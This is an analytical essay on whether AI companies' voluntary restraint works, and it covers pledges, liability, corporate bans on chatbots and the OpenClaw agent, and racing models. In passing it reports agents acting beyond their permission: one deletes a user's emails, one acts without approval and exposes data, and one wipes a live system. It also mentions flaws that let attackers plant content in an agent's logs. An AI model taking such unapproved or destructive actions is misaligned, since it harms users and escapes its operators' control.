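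The idea of slowing down did not spread as the idea of adding an auditor did. ABC News reports that Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in mid-September. He later drafted the accord, which requires nobody to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company like Meta can add an auditor for very little money, but it might lose a great deal if it fell six weeks behind a competitor. Amodei treats coordination on pace as a separate step that may need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult.

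### Who signs a pledge

Two months later, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

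Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so their absence doesn't mean they reject safety pledges in general. They may have objected to the text, to the politics of a French initiative that Washington had not joined, or to something else. Their absence matters more for the alerts, because if a flaw affects several companies' models, a warning shared among the signatories may never reach Google or Meta.

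An older pledge shows that even a clear promise can be hard to keep. In October 2022 six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. Anyone can see whether a robot is carrying a rifle, so this pledge was much more specific than the Paris Call.

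Ghost Robotics, which sells four-legged robots to the US military, did not sign the pledge. A year earlier, it had displayed one with a rifle on its back. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers using an armed robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. If that is true, the company kept its promise and somebody armed its robot anyway, or copied the design. The pledge governed six companies' own conduct, and did little to restrain a rival that never signed or a customer who resold the product.

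### What happened in the chemical industry

The AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects properly, but chemical companies have a longer record of self-regulation. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept its principles and its codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

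Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the normal level for a plant of its size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies with worse records were also more likely to have joined.

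King and Lenox's explanation is that a weak company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. In its first decade, the programme had no outside verification, and the association expelled no member for failing to comply. A careful member therefore paid for its own improvements but had to share the benefit to its reputation with careless members.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and adjusted statistically for which companies chose to join the programme. They estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, a fall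 of 69%.

The difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to use what they learn from the code about preventing one, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. If the same applies to AI, firms will readily copy limits that protect their own money, such as the wholesaler's payment threshold, but will be slower to copy limits that protect outsiders unless somebody checks.

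The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tracked industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better. Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

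These findings support embedded evaluators over signed principles, but the inspectors in Short and Toffel's study worked for governments that could fine a facility. Anthropic's evaluators have excellent access but cannot punish the company, and under the accord each signatory hires its own auditor. The finding about poor records also implies that pledges probably change the least careful developers least.

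### From common practice to legal duty

A court can turn a voluntary precaution into a legal standard without a new statute. In negligence law, a judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what other firms do is evidence of what is reasonable. If most wholesalers hold payments to bank accounts that were changed in the past week, a wholesaler that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself when its AI agent sends a customer's refund to a thief.

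The converse defence, that nobody else took the precaution either, can fail. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but this defence failed.

The appeals court held them liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. One tug company had already supplied its crews with radios, and Hand thought it was right to do so and that the others had been too slack.

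This gives a careful minority of firms more influence than it has through other firms copying it. An AI company that blocks its agents' internet access during tests shows other developers, and any judge who later hears a case against them, that the precaution exists and what it costs. However, the precedent is a US decision about an inexpensive device that would probably have prevented the loss. A six-week delay in training costs far more, and a claimant would struggle to prove that six more weeks would have prevented a particular accident. Courts also can't rule until somebody has been harmed and brought a case.

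Legislators can act earlier, and in two states they did so by basing laws on what companies were already doing. California's governor signed its law on safety frameworks in September 2025, and three months later New York enacted a similar one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The idea went from one company's policy to a legal duty in two years, which is fast for legislation.

Voluntary practice had given legislators about a dozen company frameworks to examine by 2025, and no large developer could plausibly say that writing one was impossible. But the laws adopted what the frameworks had in common, which was mostly their form. California lets each developer set its own thresholds, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. The law had no equivalent to Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped five months after the governor signed the law.

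In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues that a company that obeys AI legislation but fails to take reasonable care should still be liable for the harm it causes. This is close to Hand's reasoning about custom, applied to statutes. Such liability would preserve some incentive for companies to do more than the law requires.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Rivals have reason to be suspicious when a company asks the government to impose its own practice on everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a large developer can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over one family of models with enormous sales, but the many companies that build small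 custom models cannot.

Sacks's objection is sound arithmetically if a rule covers every company. Suppose evaluators, audits and reports cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. But a law can exempt small companies, as California does by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same expense would be less than 4%. Amodei's proposals are also aimed at frontier developers, so a software firm that adapts a model to pay a wholesaler's invoices should not need an on-site evaluator. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the final text covered such firms.

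Exemptions also carry risks, because small models can be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and modify, because the modified versions may have few safeguards. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability adjusts to the harm a company causes and does not require a regulator to predict it. But it works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A start-up worth $1 billion could pay only a fraction of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful.

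On the night of 12 September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would show they were after regulatory capture. Anthropic has since admitted evaluators and delayed its next model, which partly meets his challenge. Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that a federal law should not weaken liability. Incumbents usually want the opposite, so these positions are hard to explain if Anthropic is seeking protection.

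The usual reply to the capture charge is that voluntary practice shows a rule is workable. A legislator who wants to require embedded evaluators can now ask Anthropic how many it has, what they may read and how much staff time they take. Legislators would not have this information about an untried rule. But Anthropic's experience shows only that the rule is workable for a company with that much money, so it does not answer Sacks's point about costs. A trial at several smaller developers, before the requirement applied to them, would answer it better.

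Other critics fear that the companies will write lenient rules for themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

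The record so far supports this worry more than it supports Sacks's. The state laws exempt small developers and let large ones set their own thresholds, so they place only a light burden on the companies whose practices legislators copied. A legislature could keep what companies have already tested, such as evaluators and published frameworks, but have someone other than the companies decide when a model is too dangerous to train or release.

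## Do limits inside companies only delay adoption?

A limit may help the company that set it even if it never spreads to other firms or into law. Sceptics doubt even this because they think restraint only delays adoption.

Restraint merely delays adoption if the firm later uses the AI in the same way and no more safely. Suppose the wholesaler bans its payment agent in January and switches it on a year later with the same bank access and no new checks. The clerk has spent a year doing work the agent could have done, with no gain in safety. The delay would have been useful if the wholesaler had spent the year testing the agent on old invoices or building a check on changed bank details, or if a regulator had published a rule in that time that kept the wholesaler from building the wrong thing.

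The wholesaler might also do nothing while the software firm fixes the agent's worst faults. The wholesaler would then start with a safer agent, but mainly because other customers had run into the faults first. If every customer waits, none of them will find the faults, although losing so many sales might persuade the software firm to look for them itself.

### What became of the 2023 chatbot bans

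The first workplace bans on generative AI are old enough to follow from start to finish. In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics restricted ChatGPT after employees put confidential material into it. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes one employee who reportedly uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another who shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written. OpenAI could use such material to train its models. On 1 May, Samsung told staff that it was banning these tools at work and that they could be fired for breaking its security policies. It soon added that the ban was temporary and promised its own tools for translation and summaries.

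The ban lasted about three years. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that Samsung steered employees towards its in-house platform, Gauss, until 12 June 2026, when its consumer devices division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. The chip division had no date for doing the same at that point. Ten days after Nam's report, OpenAI announced access for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026).

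Samsung had new controls in place when it lifted the ban. Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools* reports that the business version of ChatGPT includes data protection, access management and security settings, and that Samsung tried several services on about 2,500 employees before choosing three. But the main fix was available much earlier. In the week before Samsung's memo, OpenAI said that users would be able to keep their conversations out of training, and that business subscribers would have this protection automatically. Samsung's stated reasons for lifting the ban were flexibility and faster adoption, and its executive chairman had recently called for more speed and more outside tools. The first months of the ban protected Samsung against a real leak. Much of the rest looks like mere delay, though Gauss, Samsung's own model, may have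 made up for some of it.

When Samsung returned to AI tools, it also adopted ones with more autonomy than those it had banned. The 2023 memo covered chatbots that answered questions, whereas Codex is an agent that can write software and build automated workflows. Controls designed to keep data inside the company don't determine what such an agent is allowed to change.

JPMorgan Chase took about half as long. NBC San Diego's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* reports that the bank released its LLM Suite assistant to 60,000 employees eighteen months after restricting ChatGPT. The bank built it on OpenAI's technology. An executive quoted by NBC DFW said that the bank did not want its data to train someone else's model, and that its own version let staff use the model while keeping the data protected. The restriction clearly did more than delay adoption,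 because employees got much the same model without the feature the bank had objected to.

Use then grew quickly. CeFPro Connect reports that about 250,000 employees later had access, roughly half used it daily, and the bank had begun to deploy agents for multistep tasks. JPMorgan was still building its control framework for agents in July 2026, so its careful return to chatbots is only modest evidence that it will handle agents equally well.

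Other companies also restricted chatbots and later introduced their own. Walmart gave its assistant to 50,000 employees, then to 25,000 more in eleven countries. Ensono, an IT services company, blocked public models and then rolled out an internal assistant to all 3,500 staff. NBC San Diego also cites a Cisco report in which 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI at least temporarily. The named companies appear in an article about firms that changed their minds, so bans probably lead to a better tool less often than these examples suggest. The article doesn't describe any of these companies as having waited for a law.

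### From banned chatbots to banned agents

In early 2026, companies faced a similar decision about OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent that runs on a person's own computer. The agent can read files, control the mouse and keyboard, and take instructions through apps such as WhatsApp.

Several firms responded to OpenClaw within weeks. The chief executive of Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, warned staff about it on 26 January, before any of them had installed it, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. By 8 February the Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted it, with Kakao saying it was protecting its information assets, according to Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities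 and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists flaws that let an attacker bypass the login check or plant malicious content in the software's logs, and names Meta among the companies that banned it.

Attackers were not the only danger. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that OpenClaw started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies also warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

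These refusals changed the product. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that version 2.0, announced at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing. On 29 September the project announced a further version for companies. In *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), Lin writes that organisations had mainly asked for a stronger common standard of security, safety and governance, and that most IT departments still banned such agents by default. A Slovenian report, Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), also describes mass bans and blames weak default settings. Lin was promoting the new version, but a supplier has little reason to exaggerate how many customers refuse its product.

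So the bans led to better controls, even for people who had never stopped using OpenClaw. But by late 2026, most companies had not returned to it. The enterprise version had not reached its first full release, and Franzen reports that public interest had fallen well below its March peak. Some firms may never lift their bans because nobody asks them to, in which case those firms will have lost little by banning it.

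An organisation could also build the missing controls itself. A unit of the United Nations University found that OpenClaw had no sign-in system, so it added one and ran each user's agent in a hardened container, a sealed-off software environment. UNU's *From Laptop to Organization* describes the result as a full workspace rather than a restricted demonstration. This approach is probably the best model for a firm that wants something more useful than a ban, although few small wholesalers have the engineers to build it.

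Meta's experience was less encouraging. It had banned OpenClaw but still let a similar in-house agent work inside its systems. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an engineer used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and that it acted without approval. Another employee followed its advice, which exposed company and user data to staff who were not authorised to see it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. Mann and Holmes report in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage* that the company also tied employees' performance to their use of AI. This gave staff a reason to find another agent quickly.

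AI browsers, which can read pages and click through websites for the user, met similar caution. In December 2025, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to block them for the time being, partly because they can send the contents of open tabs to an outside server. This advice doesn't show how many companies blocked them or how many have since lifted the block.

### What employees do under a ban

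A ban may also fail to stop employees from using AI tools. This unauthorised use, known as shadow use, is hard to measure because employees have reason to hide it. NBC San Diego cites a survey by the security company ExtraHop in which many firms with restrictions said their employees tended to use the forbidden tools anyway. The survey records only what employers believe, and ExtraHop sells products that detect such use.

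A larger survey, reported in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting company information into free public tools. Not all of these policies were bans, so the figure is better evidence that employees break AI rules than of how much they use AI despite a ban.

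Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT provides evidence from behaviour. The country's data protection authority imposed it over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted it about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the block. On the paper's scale, the share of Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher than that estimate on the first working day and about 21 points higher on average over the week. These searches don't show that people went on to use VPNs, but use of a hard-to-block route into the anonymity network Tor also rose by roughly 9%.

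A company can block VPNs on its own devices more easily than a country can, but employees can still use a private phone, where the company can't log or limit what they paste. Suppose 400 of a firm's 1,000 employees each put one confidential document a month into a public chatbot. If a ban persuades 300 of them to stop, leaks fall from 400 a month to 100, but the firm can no longer see the remaining ones. If the firm also offers an approved tool and only 20 people keep using the public one, leaks fall to 20 a month and everyone still has a chatbot to use. On these invented numbers, the ban helps, but it works much better as a stopgap than as a permanent policy.

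### What did going without cost?

The Italian block also lets researchers estimate how much less work people get done when they lose the tool. Three analyses of records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reached different answers.

| Analysis | Programmers compared | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two business days of the block | Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about half as likely to publish a new software release |
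| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant change in overall output, but fewer reported problems closed |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | 6.4% less code work and 8.4% less use of new programming languages |

The halving reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is the most dramatic result but the least reliable, because releases are rare and other measures of output showed no clear change even in that version. A year later, the researchers replaced that version with the larger analysis, which found no general fall.

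The newer version did find that less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 8% more likely to record some output on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and novices may have struggled to spot the errors. Experienced programmers closed fewer reported problems. This work is fairly routine, and the tool had probably helped with it.

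In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the reverse for novices, whose output gained most from access to ChatGPT. Both results could be right if novices benefited from a few days without bad answers but missed the help over a month. The longer study is more relevant to a company, since few workplace bans last only four days. But it counts only public code, and it measures the loss of one tool out of several, because Italians could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

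If a 6.4% loss had applied throughout Samsung's ban, each programmer would have lost about ten weeks' output over the three years. The figure could be lower, because Samsung had Gauss, or higher, because the tools it had banned improved greatly. Either way, the loss is substantial for the later years of the ban, when a business version with data protection was on sale.

### How far adoption has got

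Rather than ban agents outright, most companies now limit them to simple work. Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research surveyed 500 large companies worldwide. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks, and that 16% had deployed agents company-wide.

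A less formal count had similar results. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik met executives from 180 companies in late 2025. About half the companies were experimenting with prototypes, 25% were moving prototypes into normal use, 13% were scaling up and 12% had not started. None had reached what Rishi called autonomous AI. Infosys and Rubrik both sell help with these problems, and neither sample represents business as a whole.

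Official statistics cover ordinary firms better but rarely separate agents from other AI. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2025) found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI that year. That includes simple tools such as speech recognition, so the share with an agent that acts alone must have been much smaller. The 16% from the Infosys survey describes the large companies that have gone furthest, so it is a poor estimate for wholesalers.

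Infosys and HfS attribute the slow pace mostly to restraint, concluding that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling." Their best evidence is that only 12% of firms were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data and only 16% thought their security could readily handle agent-specific threats. Rishi also named security and governance as the main obstacle.

The 60% figure is more ambiguous. A company might keep its agents on simple tasks because it fears mistakes, or because agents save the most money there. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software company QBurst, told Business Standard that most enterprises can't yet justify the most powerful models and should use cheaper ones. At the hospital group Mass General Brigham, Rakesh Jain was waiting to see which agents its software suppliers would build, to avoid paying for the same thing twice. Both reasons are commercial.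 In Eurostat's survey, firms that had considered AI without adopting it most often cited a lack of expertise.

One way to separate these motives is to imagine that perfect controls became free tomorrow. A bank with an agent waiting behind an approval step would release it at once. Jain would still wait for the suppliers, and a firm with scattered records would still have to organize them for an agent to use. Restraint is therefore probably a better explanation for why companies let their agents do so little than for why so many companies have no agents. Lowe's, a US home improvement chain, fits this pattern. It gave its 250,000 store employees an assistant that answers questions about products, and they adopted it faster than any earlier technology. Lowe's had little reason to hold back, because a wrong answer about paint does limited damage.

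### Accidents at early movers and losses from waiting

Companies that adopted AI agents early have had expensive failures. *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (Axios, 2026) reports that a person at Amazon Web Services set an agent's permissions wrongly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. It also quotes a warning that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively are having more failed deployments and security incidents. Those teams probably also release more software, so their failures could increase even if each release were as safe as before.

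Waiting would not necessarily have prevented the outage. Someone can set permissions wrongly in an agent's third year as easily as in its first, unless the company has used the time to build a check that catches the mistake. Waiting would not necessarily have prevented Meta's data exposure either, but a rule requiring approval before the agent acted might have, without delaying adoption.

Losses from waiting attract much less attention than losses from moving early. Jain described an agent that could learn from several radiologists and find tumours in dense tissue that any one of them might miss. If such a tool works, some patients are diagnosed late each year it is unavailable, but newspapers won't report that the tool would have caught their tumours. Public evidence therefore makes moving early look worse compared with waiting than it is.

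However, a hospital can get most of that benefit without giving up human control. Jain wants doctors to validate everything before anyone acts on it, and a tool that marks a suspicious scan for a doctor is still useful under that rule. Restraint does the most harm when a company treats a limit on autonomy as a reason not to use the tool at all.

Suppose full automation would save the wholesaler's clerk 50 hours a month, worth €18,000 a year at €30 an hour, and would catch forged invoices worth €6,000 a year that the clerk misses. A total ban would therefore lose €24,000 a year. If nine invoices in ten are below €500, an agent that pays only those saves €16,200 of the clerk's time. If it may also hold any suspicious invoice for review, it catches the forgeries as well. The wholesaler then gains €22,200 a year while the clerk still approves every large payment. It would need a very good reason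 to ban the agent for a year instead, such as a known flaw that lets outsiders take control of the agent.

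## Does restraint shift risk to less cautious competitors?

When the wholesaler bans its payment agent, it loses the savings, but no other company's agent starts paying its invoices. Most limits that deployers set likewise don't move the activity to another company. A developer's limits can, because a customer who can't get a capability from one developer may buy it from another. This shift is known as displacement. If the second developer is careless enough, the first one's caution makes accidents more likely.

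### A test for displacement

Suppose a careful firm declines *q* units of some activity, for example 100 requests to run a powerful agent unattended. Each would have carried a risk *a* of a serious accident. Rivals take up a share *d* of the requests, at a risk *b* each. The expected number of accidents changes by:

*q* × (*d* × *b* − *a*)

Restraint backfires when *d*, the share of declined requests that rivals take, is greater than *a*/*b*, where *a* is the careful firm's accident rate per request and *b* is the rivals' rate. With invented rates of 1% for *a* and 3% for *b*, the break-even share is one third. If the careful firm declines 100 requests, it avoids 1 expected accident. Rivals add 1.5 expected accidents if they take half of those requests, which is a net increase, but only 0.6 if they take a fifth, which is a net decrease.

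The displacement argument therefore holds only if rivals are both available and considerably more careless. If *b* were 1.25%, rivals would have to take more than 80% of the declined requests for restraint to make things worse. A developer that considers itself only slightly safer than its competitors can't also claim that the world depends on it continuing to compete.

The test leaves out three effects. Rivals may copy the restraint, which lowers *b*, and a delay may give other people time to build defences. But the careful firm may also lose revenue, staff and influence over future rules, which could raise risks for years. The test counts only what rivals do *because* the firm held back, so if they would have sold the same capability to the same customers anyway, those sales do not count as risk shifted by the restraint.

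### Why racing makes developers less careful

Economists and AI researchers have mostly modelled what determines *b*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they later published in a journal in 2016, describe several teams competing to build the first transformative AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
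- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. Cutting its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But among *n* equal teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team stays at full safety.

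The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every row. Having fewer teams does too, although in the middle column extra teams can lower the risk when *µ* is large. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown, because when they are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

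*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. It finds that revealing capabilities can intensify competition but can also ease it, because rivals may discover that they are far apart.

The model provides some support for restraint. If one of three teams withdraws, at full enmity and with no information, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, even though somebody still builds the AI, because the remaining teams have less competition and take more care. However, all the teams in the model choose their safety in the same way, so the one that withdraws is no more careful than the others. The model therefore excludes the most worrying case of displacement, in which the safest firm leaves.

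### Pledges with and without a penalty

A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models whether voluntary commitments can slow such a race. Pairs of developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Working unsafely costs nothing and is faster, but the developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

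In the model, with an unsafe speed of 1.5, taking the risk is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Between 33% and 78%, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe developers win and others copy them.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses may work unsafely without punishment, but if a developer pledges and then works unsafely, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the penalty.

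With this option, unsafe work becomes less common in the middle zone while low-risk innovation continues, whereas punishing all unsafe work suppresses some worthwhile risk-taking. In much of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to work safely with a partner who has pledged, punish that partner for cheating, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses to pledge. Anthropic moved closer to this conditional caution when it dropped its promise to pause.

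In Han and colleagues' model, some developers pledge and then work unsafely when punishing a developer that breaks its pledge slows the punisher just as much. Han and colleagues conclude that a self-organised scheme needs an effective penalty, and suggest that damage to the violator's public reputation could be one. The public endorsements of pacing in September 2026 had no penalty, so in the model's terms they were closer to announcements than to pledges.

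The model also rests on the generous assumption that only the developer that took the risk loses its gains in a disaster. If a disaster also harms careful rivals and the public, as people fear with advanced AI, a developer has less reason to be safe than it does in the model.

### Is slowing down a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual term for a situation in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Both will then race, even if they have promised to slow down.

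But racing alone might earn only 2, because the racer could cause a disaster that ruins its own business. Each developer then prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

Public statements fit the second version better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that at the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a profit-seeking chief executive would want to race even if every competitor paused. However, these statements didn't commit either company to a pause.

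*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit alone would make rivals slow down. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Suppose racing would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Pacing, or slowing to the speed safety research can match, would then cost each firm 5 percentage points of growth. If racing adds a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by pacing together once that risk exceeds 5% a year. At 4%, both would rather race because they count only their own profits, even though almost anyone else would find that risk outrageous.

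Even when pacing would benefit the firms, they may still race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

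*Racing to Ruin* adds that trust can matter more than the payoffs. In one version of that model, each firm would stop if its rival did but suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. Both race until disaster strikes if trust is low, while with more trust they may stop immediately or still race to the end. Better monitoring can temporarily make matters worse, because each firm may wait until it sees the other stop.

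*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier, describing a race in which players carry on "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". If a catastrophe would hurt a firm equally whoever caused it, and would be just as likely if the firm held back, the firm can't avoid the loss by slowing down, so only the prize affects its decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma framing, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too and is therefore against a racer's own interest.

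These positions differ mainly on whether one firm's restraint changes the total risk. Restraint lowers it if rivals would reach the same capability later, or would race less hard without a competitor close behind, but not if they would reach it on the same day with the same safeguards.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence for the second possibility. The experiment paired people in a game where a safe move advanced them 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

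In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. If developers behave similarly, a firm that slows down could make its rivals less likely to take risks, because they would have seen a safe move and would be ahead. But the firm would be behind, and so more tempted to abandon its restraint. This is only suggestive evidence about developers, because the players were not running companies and the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

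### What happened after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

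Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely.

The capabilities Anthropic withheld spread almost immediately. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use it, so the gap was at most 23 days. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*, a second-hand source, reports that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months. If that is right, Anthropic badly overestimated how long rivals would take to catch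 up.

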